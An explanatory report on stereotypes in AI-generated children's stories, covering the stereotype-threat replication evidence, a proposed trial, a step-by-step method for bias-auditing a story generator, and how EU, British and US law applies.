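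Some indirect evidence comes from research on how people experience belonging to a group. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy describes nine studies she co-wrote, with more than 8,500 participants. They found that worries about being devalued because of one's group are nearly universal but depend on the situation. These worries include doubts about belonging and fears that others will deny or erase part of one's identity. A child who never sees children like themselves in stories might plausibly feel something similar, but the studies did not test whether stories cause such worries.

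Parents who buy books partly protect daughters from the shortage of heroines. In Lewis's data, books with a female main character went mostly to girls, and this tendency was about twice as strong as the tendency for books with a male main character to go to boys. A parent in a bookshop can choose a book with a girl on the cover. Somebody who asks a generator for a story about a bear doesn't choose the bear's gender, and will usually get a male bear or one without a gender. So a switch to generated stories could harm girls more than boys, even if books overall had as few heroines as generated stories do.

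The absence of female characters is also the difference that an experiment could detect most easily, because a child can tell whether the rabbit in a story is a girl, while half an extra word about agency is hard for anyone to notice.

### Stereotype threat after the replications

Shieh and colleagues make the strongest claim about harm. They write in their abstract that generated texts contain stereotypes "known to trigger psychological harms", including stereotype threat. They base this on priming experiments, in which psychologists show people certain words and measure how their behaviour changes. They say such priming can lower the performance of women in quantitative classes and of Black and Latino students in all subjects. They add that priming can work without readers noticing it, and may even work better that way.

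To link priming experiments to AI-generated stories, researchers have compared the names and pronouns in their stories with word lists from those experiments. One list for gender includes "doll", "lipstick" and "pink", but also "she", "her", "mother" and "sister". This is weak evidence of harm, because almost any story about a girl contains some of those words, even one in which she becomes an astronaut.

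The experiments have also held up badly. In an influential 2005 study by Johns, Schmader and Martens, women did much worse on a maths test when the researchers presented it as a measure of gender differences. *Registered Replication Report* describes eight direct repetitions of that study, with 1,502 participants in all. Between 2016 and 2017, Dutch psychologists ran a similar experiment with schoolchildren, most of them 13 or 14. Some pupils read in the introduction to their test that boys and girls had done equally well on it in the past, and others read that they hadn't.

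| Study | Women or girls | Effect of the threat on their scores (d) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2005 | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Eight repetitions | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |
| Dutch schools | 1,036 | −0.05 | −0.18 to 0.07 |

The intervals show that both large studies are compatible with a very small effect or none, and clearly rule out anything near the original. The commentary *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* calls the eight repetitions the most rigorous test of such an effect so far.

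The Dutch study is more relevant to children. The psychologists published their analysis plan in advance and tried to create conditions that favoured an effect, for example by deducting points for wrong guesses to raise the pressure. They found no effect on hard or easy questions, or among the pupils who cared most about maths, possibly because relatively few of the girls believed the stereotype. Most thought girls did as well as boys on such tests, or better.

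A story that merely mentions a girl is a much subtler cue than an announcement about a test. Shieh and colleagues suggest that subtlety may strengthen the effect, but PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* reports that, across many experiments, blatant cues tended to have stronger effects than subtle ones. In conditions like those of a real high-stakes test, the effects ranged from negligible to small. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* tested a cue closer to a passing mention. Reminding Asian women of identities that people associate with being good or bad at maths made no difference to their results in a maths exam.

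The evidence on race is less settled. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated earlier experiments at a historically Black university and found that stereotype threat had no effect on students' performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. Students there might be less exposed to stereotype threat than Black students at mostly White institutions. According to Murphy, a forthcoming meta-analysis shows the effect on women's maths scores fading over time, while the effect on Black people's test results persists. She also mentions a very large test with Black students that is still in progress. This may be the study that Forscher, Taylor and colleagues, including Murphy, registered in advance in *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (2020).

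Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, rejects the idea that the replications have refuted it. She defines it as the worry that others will judge you by a stereotype, and says lower scores are only one possible consequence. In her view, they appear only if the worry is active, the test has real stakes, and it is hard enough to push people to their limits. Critics reply that the original definition was about actually confirming the stereotype, and that its reputation shouldn't carry over to a new definition.

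The two sides lead to almost the same conclusion about bedtime stories. A child about to fall asleep isn't taking a difficult test with consequences, so by Murphy's own conditions the child's performance is not at risk. A story in a reading exam might meet those conditions, and the question about race remains open there. Still, stereotype threat is generally a poor reason to audit a story generator, and the case for such audits would be stronger without it.

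### Whether small doses add up

A common reply is that children hear stories every night, so even a tiny effect could grow. Block and colleagues make a version of this argument, suggesting that repeated stories might have stronger and longer-lasting effects than their two. Whether that is right depends mainly on how much of an effect survives until the next story. Suppose a child hears one story a night, each has the same effect, and the same share of the accumulated effect remains a day later. Then the total approaches a limit:

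Long-run effect = effect of one story ÷ (1 − share that remains after a day)

Suppose a child hears one story a night and each story has an effect of 0.01. If none of that effect remains the next day, the total never exceeds 0.01, however many stories the child hears. If half remains each day, the total approaches 0.02, and if 90 percent remains, it approaches 0.10. Real learning is more complicated, but the example shows why knowing that a child hears stories every night isn't enough to work out their total effect. For generated stories, both the effect of one story and the share that remains the next day are unknown.

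How long such effects last seems to vary a lot. The effects of many methods for reducing adults' automatic racial bias wear off within a day, but Block and colleagues also cite a study in which television programmes with counter-stereotyped content reduced racial bias for up to four weeks. Those programmes contradicted a common bias, whereas a stereotyped bedtime story usually agrees with what a child hears elsewhere, so it has less to overcome but may also add less that is new.

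Repetition therefore doesn't have to turn small influences into large ones. Someone who argues that it does so for children needs evidence from children.

### A trial that could settle it

Experiments have shown that short, strongly stereotyped or counter-stereotyped stories can change how quickly children associate a gender with maths or reading, at least for a few minutes. Years of one-sided stories could plausibly affect what children expect of themselves and others, and the effect may be stronger if the child is the hero. But neither these experiments nor the studies of AI-generated stories measured how generated stories affect the children who read them, so a trial would have to test this directly.

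It could recruit families with children aged four to eight who already use a story app, and randomly assign each family to one of three groups for six months:

- The first group gets the app as it is sold.
- The second gets the same app with a correction that balances who appears in the stories and what they do.
- The third reads ordinary picture books.

Comparing the two versions of the app would show the effect of the stereotypes, because both versions would use the same model, story length and pictures. Comparing the app with books would show whether families who switch from books to generated stories are worse off. The researchers would have to check that children enjoy both versions equally, since a correction that made the stories dull could change how often families use the app. They should also keep every story to know what each child heard. No child would hear stories more stereotyped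 than those already on sale, which removes the most obvious ethical objection.

The main measures should be outcomes that parents care about. Researchers who don't know which group a child is in could ask the child who can be a pilot or a nurse, let the child choose between activities, and have the child make up a story about a bear. The child's story would show whether the child has picked up a pattern in the model's stories, such as making every bear male. They could also include a sorting test like Block's for comparison. The researchers should repeat all the measures three months after the stories stop, to see which effects last.

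The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect it needs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual statistical threshold, the number of children in each group is roughly:

Children per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | Children per group |
|---|---|
| 0.49, as between Block's two maths groups | 66 |
| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
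| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect of 0.20 would therefore take about 1,200 children across the three groups, plus extra to allow for families who drop out. Assigning whole school classes instead would take more, because classmates tend to resemble each other. With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.10 between classmates, the study would need 3.4 times as many children. A university team probably couldn't recruit enough children to detect effects as small as 0.05, but a company whose app already reaches thousands of families might.

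The researchers should state in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, if they find no clear difference, one side will say that the stories are harmless and the other that the trial was too small. They should also recruit enough children from ethnic minorities to study them separately, because an average over mostly White children could hide an effect on children whose ethnic groups are missing from the stories.

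Researchers could start with a cheaper study that repeats Block's experiment with real generated stories, assigns the control group at random, and tests the children again a day and a week later. This wouldn't show what months of stories do, but it would provide first estimates of the two numbers missing from the formula, the effect of one story and the share of that effect that remains.

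## How a bias audit of a story generator works

Suppose a company is about to release a reading app for children aged five to eight. A child chooses the hero's future job from a menu of 40 and can add an idea, such as a dragon. The app writes a story of about 150 words and draws a picture for it. The company rents its language model from a larger developer and adds its own instructions and filters. It hires an auditor to check the stories for gender stereotypes.

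The work has ten steps:

1. State the harm of concern.
2. Choose prompts like those that families will use.
3. Decide what to compare the stories with.
4. Generate many stories for each prompt.
5. Extract the characters and their traits.
6. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
7. Have people check the measures.
8. Apply a threshold.
9. Report the results.
10. Repeat the audit after each update.

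The auditor should settle the first three steps and the threshold in writing before generating any stories. Otherwise the auditor could easily try several measures and report only the one the app passes.

### Stating the harm

The auditor can test whether the app's stories give some jobs mainly to men and others mainly to women. The company may also worry that girls who use the app will come to think that engineers are men, but an audit can't show whether this happens, because no child takes part in it.

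An audit's findings depend on a measure that could be wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, the abstract thing somebody wants to know about, from its operationalisation, the thing they measure. One of its examples is software that chose American patients for extra medical care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their care had cost less. Only 18 percent of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Counting "he" and "she" in a story is also a stand-in, and the auditor has to check that it measures what it is meant to measure.

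### Why a standard test is not enough

The easiest audit would reuse a bias score that the model's developer has already published. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a standard short test predicts bias in realistic tasks, including writing bedtime stories. The short test gives the model only the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male, like "he", or female, like "she".

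For the realistic tasks, models wrote three kinds of text about people in the same 40 occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job
- a persona, which is a profile of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product
- a short paragraph for someone learning English

The models that looked least biased on the short test generally did not look least biased in the longer texts, so the short test was a poor substitute. Across three measures of bias and three tasks, the rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. For bedtime stories alone, they were −0.07, 0.36 and 0.57. The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on the short test by all three measures, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, the number expected from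 a random pick.

Results on the realistic tasks barely predicted one another either. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. If the reading app also offered grammar exercises, those exercises would need their own test.

These correlations are uncertain because only seven models took the short test. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to differ clearly from zero, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its results give no reason to trust the short test, but they don't prove it useless. The test was somewhat better at showing which jobs a given model treats as male. Within each Llama 2 model, when Lum and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, how strongly a job leaned male on the short test correlated at 0.34 to 0.51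 with how strongly it leaned male in bedtime stories.

The models are also too old for any company to build a new app on them. They include Llama 2, Flan-PaLM and a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Newer studies have reached similar conclusions, though none repeats the experiment exactly.

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this kind of audit. It adapts BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test on which Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly perfect. A typical item describes a man and a woman who both left graduate school, one to start a family and the other for a job, without saying who did which. Ten models continued the stories, and GPT-4 then read each one and answered questions about who had done what. A model's bias in these stories was not positively correlated with its bias on the multiple-choice questions, in English or in Korean. Within a model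 family, the more capable models tended to be less biased on the questions but more biased in the stories.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Different bias benchmarks often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders, and the study's findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result reported in commercial releases, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to other bias scores, so a model may do well on BBQ mainly because it reasons well. The team notes that weak correlations don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since bias may be several different things.

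The auditor needs to generate stories, because a multiple-choice test may not show what bias appears in them. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found positive correlations between tests with similar designs, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing bedtime stories.

### Choosing the prompts

The 40 jobs come from the app's menu, and children in a trial could suggest typical ideas to add. OpenAI's study of its chatbots used real requests from users, after removing personal details. A company with a new app has fewer such requests, but even a few hundred would show whether children ask for stories about astronauts or talking bears.

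The auditor should also vary the wording of the prompts. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight recent models on 200 stereotyped statements, using hundreds of prompt templates. It then simulated small audits of 200 responses per model and compared each with the full results. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.6 percentage points on average, while those that spread the same number of responses over many templates were off by less than 2. The models made forced choices rather than writing stories, so the exact figures won't apply to the app, but varying the wording doesn't require any more responses.

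Some of the variation in answers between wordings is noise. When Gan and colleagues asked the same question in three different ways, 10.5 percent of the answers changed at least once, but 6.3 percent changed even when they repeated the identical question three times.

### Three scores for the same stories

Lum and colleagues measured bias in three ways. For each occupation, they calculated the share of stories about males and the share about females. They called the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation the stereotypical one.

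Neutrality = average over all jobs of |male share − female share|

Skew = average over all jobs of (male share − female share)

Stereotype = average over all jobs of (stereotypical share − counter-stereotypical share)

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored. A higher neutrality score means a less neutral model, despite the score's name. The table applies the formulas to four invented generators and two jobs.

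| Generator | Male carpenters | Male nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mostly male | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Even | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit needs more than one score. The stereotyped generator has a perfect skew score because its male carpenters and female nurses cancel out. The mostly male generator has a perfect stereotype score, even though girls who use it would rarely read about a heroine. The neutrality score detects a problem in each of the first three generators but doesn't show that the problems differ.

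When Lum's team looked for the least biased model, they chose the one with the lowest score, even if that score was negative. By that rule, a generator that wrote only heroines would rank as the least biased on skew, so the target for the app should be a skew of zero.

All three formulas have a target built in. A generator whose carpenters and nurses matched the real workforce would score badly on neutrality and stereotype. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness measures are really disputes about values, and that people should debate them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. The company could defend equal shares by saying that its stories are about what children might become. New York's audits of hiring software compare how often the software selects people from each group. The company can't simply borrow that comparison, because a story generator doesn't select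 people.

### How many stories to generate

Lum's team generated 30 stories per job for most models. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is for one job:

Standard error = √(4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of the difference between the male and female shares is √(4p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the male share and n is the number of stories. For 30 stories from a generator that is equally likely to make the astronaut male or female, this is √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18. About 95 percent of results fall within two standard errors of the true value, or 0.36 in this case. If 20 of the 30 astronauts are male, the difference is 0.33, which such a generator could produce by chance.

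The average over 40 jobs is much more precise:

Standard error of the skew = 0.18 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.03

A sample of 1,200 stories is enough to detect an overall tilt towards male heroes, but too small to show much about any one job, such as astronaut. To measure the tilt for each job to within 0.10, the auditor needs about 375 stories per job, or 15,000 in total. If the app works in four languages, the total rises to 60,000.

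Chance differences also raise the neutrality score, because the formula ignores minus signs and they add up instead of cancelling out. With 30 stories per job, a perfectly even-handed generator would score about 0.15 instead of zero. With 64 stories, the number Lum's team used for the Flan-PaLM models, it would score about 0.10. The auditor can correct for this by simulating coin tosses for the same number of stories and comparing the app's score with the result.

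To find which jobs are responsible for a difference, the auditor could follow Le Jeune and colleagues, who first tested whether one trait depended on another at all and only then looked for the specific combinations responsible. Like them, the auditor would have to correct for false alarms, because checking 40 jobs requires 40 tests.

### Stories without "he" or "she"

Lum's team counted a story as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. They dropped stories that had no gendered pronouns. The table shows how these rules would apply to 30 stories about one job from three invented apps.

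| App | Male | Female | No gendered pronouns | Skew after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Apps A and B get the same score, although a girl who uses B would almost never get a story with a heroine. B's score is also based on only two stories, which raises the standard error from 0.18 to 0.71. App C gets the worst possible score, the same as an app with 30 male heroes out of 30. Parents may disagree about whether C is better or worse than that app, but they can't judge without knowing how many stories the auditor dropped.

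The auditor should therefore publish all three shares. As the animal stories showed, a model can avoid gender in most of its stories and have almost no female characters in the rest. Lum's method would also omit from its results any hero whom the story calls "they".

Counting pronouns, like other word counts, also mixes up the hero with the other characters. Having a language model read each story and record the hero's gender, who solves the problem, and who needs help would be better. GPT-4 answered 97 percent of reading questions correctly when Jin and colleagues tested it on BBQ's short passages, though they warn that it may make more mistakes with longer texts. Le Jeune's team checked its extraction by hand only in English and French.

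### Checking the measures with people

People and software will usually agree about whether a hero is a girl. They are less likely to agree about traits. *Once Upon a Bias* found that word counts only weakly matched readers' judgments of agency. To check the software, the auditor could have three people read a sample of 500 stories without seeing its answers.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways in which a measure can fail. The table turns some of them into questions about the app.

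| Property | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does a second batch of stories give nearly the same score? |
| Content validity | Do the measures cover all of the stated harm, including what the heroes do? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with a measure already known to work? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score change with something irrelevant, such as the length of the story? |

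A system for rating teachers showed poor reliability when it gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Convergent validity, or agreement with another measure of the same thing, can be misleading if both measures have the same flaw. For example, two dictionaries of agency words might agree perfectly because both count the wolf's actions as well as the heroine's.

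*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did, so the scoring method can affect the results more than what the auditor set out to measure.

The OpenAI team found a useful precaution. When they told GPT-4o which of two answers had gone to a woman and which to a man, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the labels. They got more sensible ratings by hiding the labels and making GPT-4o work out which answer fitted the stereotype of which group. Eloundou and colleagues also corrected for chance:

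Net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

Suppose an app writes about a nurse half the time and an engineer half the time, whoever the child is. In a quarter of the pairs of stories, the girl will get a nurse and the boy an engineer, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter will have the reverse, so the net rate (stereotyped pairs minus reversed pairs) is zero.

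### What the audit costs

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At 150 words each, 60,000 stories contain 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens. List prices vary widely between models, so the table is based on an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens. The other assumptions are that a rater spends three minutes on each story and earns $20 an hour, and that the auditor charges $100 an hour.

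| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 60,000 stories | 12 million tokens | $180 |
| Have three people rate 500 stories | 75 hours | $1,500 |
| Have three people rate all 60,000 | 9,000 hours | $180,000 |
| Plan, analyse and report | 240 hours | $24,000 |

Even at five times the assumed price, the stories would cost only $900. Failed attempts, the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer, and the model that reads the stories would add to this. But the main cost is skilled work, which depends little on the number of stories, so auditors would save little by generating too few. They have a strong financial reason to let software do most of the reading, which makes the human check on a sample more important.

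### Setting the threshold and reporting

The app should pass only if the whole 95 percent interval for its skew lies within an acceptable range. Passing it whenever the auditor finds no statistically significant difference would reward companies for small audits, because a test with 30 stories will miss all but the largest differences. Suppose the company accepts a skew between −0.1 and 0.1, or at most 55 heroes of one gender for every 45 of the other. With 1,200 stories, the interval extends about 0.06 in each direction, so the app passes only if its measured skew is within 0.04 of zero. With 15,000 stories, the measured skew can be up to about 0.08 from zero, so a company with a fair app benefits from a larger test.

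The limit of 0.1 is a judgement about portrayal, and no study of children shows that it is the right one, so the report should give the company's reasons for it. To allow for ungendered stories, the company could add a second rule, for example that girls are the heroes of at least a third of all stories and boys of at least a third.

Gan's team recommends that reports of bias scores document the kind of task and the wording of the prompts. For the app, the report should also include:

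- the version of the app, the exact version of the model and the date
- the number of stories generated and dropped, with the reasons
- all three scores with their intervals, and the results for each job
- how well people agreed with the software

Parents would probably learn more from a few typical stories than from any of the scores, so the report should include some, chosen at random.

### Testing the app instead of the model

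The auditor should generate the stories through the app itself, even if the developer has audited the model, because children will use the model with the company's instructions and filters, and perhaps with a memory of earlier stories. These can affect bias a lot. For example, ChatGPT can learn a user's name from its memory feature or from a profile that the user writes. Ratings of harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high with the memory feature as with the profile, even though the model was the same. The auditor should therefore include accounts that have been in use for a while.

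Each language needs its own test. In Jin's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias score of the ten models in English, at 0.10, but the second-highest in Korean, at 0.24. The English and Korean tests covered partly different stereotypes, so language may not explain the whole gap. Some languages may also need different measures. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so Lum's method would drop almost every Turkish story, and the auditor would have to rely on names and words like "girl".

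An audit of the text alone also misses the pictures. The app might write a story about an engineer without mentioning gender and then draw a man. A five-year-old who can't read yet may decide who the engineer is from the picture. The auditor should record the hero's apparent gender in the picture separately from the text, and count how often the two disagree. This takes more human work, because software trained to recognise people in photographs may fail on drawings.

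### Updates and tuning to the test

An audit describes the app only at the time of testing. The model's developer may later change the model without changing its name, so the app's stories could become more stereotyped even if the company changes nothing. Muthukumarana's team recorded the exact identifier of every model for this reason. If the developer offers versions that stay unchanged, the company can choose one and switch only after a new audit.

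The company can also run a small check every month by generating 1,200 stories, which would cost about $4 at the price assumed above. Comparing one month with the next would detect a change in skew of about 0.11 four times out of five. If the check finds such a change, the company can pay for a full audit.

Finally, companies may adapt to the test. A company that knows the 40 jobs could balance the heroes for those jobs and leave every other story as it was. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since people tend to fix the problems they measure. The auditor can keep some prompts secret, including stories about animals and jobs that aren't on the menu, and replace them for each audit. If the app does much better on the published prompts than on the secret ones, it has probably been tuned to the test.

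Some ways of passing the test would be real improvements. If the app chose each hero's gender at random, it would meet the targets for all three of Lum's scores, and girls would find as many heroines as heroes in the stories. But a girl engineer might still wait for her brother to repair a bridge, so the auditor also has to record who solves the problem.

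## What the law requires, and how one bias audit law has worked

The European Union's AI Act, one of the broadest AI laws in the world, doesn't require anyone to test a story generator for stereotypes before children use it. The main British and American rules on children and AI deal with other dangers, such as sexual content and self-harm. China comes closest to requiring such a test, although it assesses each answer separately. New York City requires bias audits, but only of hiring software, and researchers have found few published results.

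### Classroom stories under the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One way for a system to be high-risk is to have a use that appears on a list in the Act. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as it stands after the amendments of July 2026. It has four entries for education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
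- evaluating what pupils have learned
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

Story writing is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, gives examples for each entry on the list. Under the draft, a system that evaluates learning is high-risk only if its assessments count towards a final grade or qualification. Tutoring programs that give feedback and programs that adjust the difficulty of course materials are not high-risk. Neither is software that pupils use by choice, unless it leads to a recognised certificate. The draft doesn't discuss story writing, but a tool that only writes stories has even less influence on grades than a tutoring program does.

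A story generator could become high-risk if its maker added grading. Suppose the reading app from the audit example asked questions about each story and sent the teacher a graded report at the end of each unit. The Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system, provided that teachers use the reports when deciding grades. The app's maker would have new duties even though the stories hadn't changed.

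The boundary is less clear for an app that measures how well a child reads and then picks the next story. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe such an app, but the draft guidelines leave adaptive programs out. The omission matters because Weissburg's team found that models chose explanations of different difficulty for pupils from richer and poorer families. A child who gets slightly easier texts every week could fall behind without receiving a grade from the app. The guidelines aren't binding, but according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), enforcement authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

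The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only in areas already on it, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. It could therefore add story writing for schools, but probably not bedtime stories at home. Among other things, it would have to consider whether people can opt out, whether their age makes them vulnerable, and whether there are reports of harm or serious concern. Pupils are young and can't easily opt out of the texts their teacher hands out, but the case for adding school stories is weaker on harm, because evidence of harm to children is missing.

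### What a high-risk label would add

Even if story generators were high-risk, the Act would not guarantee the kind of audit described in the previous section. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, refers to a duty to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company could argue that this duty doesn't cover a story in which the brother always fights the dragon, because the story doesn't deny anyone a school place. A parents' group could reply that equality is a fundamental right. The Act doesn't settle the dispute, because it sets no measure or threshold for stereotypes in stories.

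The duty is also part of the Act's rules on the data used to train and test a system. The study of OLMo 3 showed that a developer can check its sample answers and still fail to predict who will appear in the stories. A company that rents its model may have no access to the training data.

The company would also check its own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes this "internal control" for high-risk education systems. The full sentence, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, gives no role to an outside assessment body.

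The July amendments describe detecting and correcting bias as "a substantial public interest". They also allow companies whose systems are not high-risk to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find harmful biases. But the provision "does not create any obligation" to look for them. Auditors of stories rarely need this permission, since they can invent the children in their test prompts. It could help researchers who want to study real families' requests or find out whether a trial affects children from minorities differently.

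### Talking toys

AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product such as a toy, but only if the AI is either a safety component of the toy or the regulated product itself, and the toy rules require an outside assessment. A component can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give software that recommends music in a connected toy as an example that does not meet this test.

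The draft includes mental health, but its example is psychological trauma that seriously affects a person's ability to do ordinary tasks. If a girl gradually comes to think that explorers are boys, the effect on her would fall far short of that standard.

A talking toy might still become high-risk because its answers could lead to physical injury, as the toy panda's could when it listed places to find knives. If regulators treated the panda's language model as a safety component for that reason, and the toy also met the condition on outside assessment, the high-risk duties would require its maker to consider bias in the toy's stories. The maker could not avoid the high-risk label by self-certifying the toy under official standards, because the draft states that this choice does not affect the classification.

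The European Union also has a new toy safety regulation, which covers products for play by children under 14 and will require makers to assess a toy's safety before they sell it. Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* gives 1 August 2030 as the date when the regulation replaces the current directive from 2009. According to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, makers should, where appropriate, ensure that digital toys do not put children's mental health at risk. This duty is unusual because it applies before release and concerns children's minds. But the other hazards the Parliament lists are physical, such as chemicals, electricity and fire, and neither summary mentions stereotypes.

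### Later dates and products already on sale

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2026. The July amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would follow were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

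Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though high-risk systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk toy in July 2028, it can keep selling toys of the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the language model inside a toy could change its stories considerably without changing how it looks, so how much this exemption matters will depend largely on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

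Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound must already mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. They had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems on sale before August 2026. The mark shows that a machine produced the story, but a company can add it without checking what the story contains.

### The largest platforms and the model developers

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets stricter duties for the few platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and the rights of the child, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

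The July amendments make these assessments and audits the starting point for judging AI inside such services. A story feature in a major search engine could therefore face something like a pre-deployment bias check. But the company itself first identifies the risks, and its auditor can check whether it has met its obligations without generating any stories. A bedtime story app with a few thousand users is far below the threshold for these requirements.

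The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to manage "systemic" risks. The EU's code of practice for these developers singles out four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers are supposed to consider other risks too, but the code contains no test for stereotypes in stories.

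### British rules for online services and schools

Britain's Online Safety Act requires certain services to assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful content. It covers search engines and services on which users can encounter other users' content. The Act generally does not cover a story app in which a child exchanges messages only with a model, but it may apply if families can share their stories through the app.

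Even then, the Act's categories don't fit stereotypes well. They include content that is abusive about people's race, religion, sex or disability, and content that incites hatred against them, but a story about a timid princess does neither. Another category covers content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. A regulator using it against stereotyped stories would need evidence about children that researchers don't yet have. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, but those duties wouldn't cover stereotypes in stories, because they aren't illegal.

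The Children's Code, issued by Britain's data protection regulator, covers personal data handled by apps and connected toys that children are likely to use. Companies must assess the risks of their data use before launch and should collect no more data than they need. An app that writes stories about dragons may not need the child's gender, and without that information it can't write gentler stories for girls. The code could therefore reduce one kind of bias by accident, but it would not address the lack of female bears in the stories.

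England's education department published product safety standards for generative AI in schools in January 2025 and expanded them in January 2026. Under the standards, suppliers should filter harmful content, test products with a realistic range of users, and test new versions before release. The 2026 version added material on children's mental health and on their cognitive, emotional and social development. The standards are the closest British equivalent to a pre-deployment test of a classroom story generator, but they are guidance rather than law and set no measure or limit for stereotypes.

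State schools may have a stronger duty under general equality law. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. A school that buys a story generator might also have to ask the supplier about bias. But facial recognition can lead to an arrest, so a court might expect much less of a school choosing a storytelling app.

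### American state laws and federal opposition

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Some talking toys may fit the definition, but a simple story app probably doesn't. Lawmakers removed a requirement for third-party audits from the bill before passing it.

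In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media revived the idea of independent audits. They had been backing rival ballot measures in California, but agreed on a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included independent audits of risks to children. These audits would address the problem of companies choosing their own tests, but would not automatically cover stereotypes. A state senator also proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots, which would keep generated stories out of those toys but would not affect apps or classrooms.

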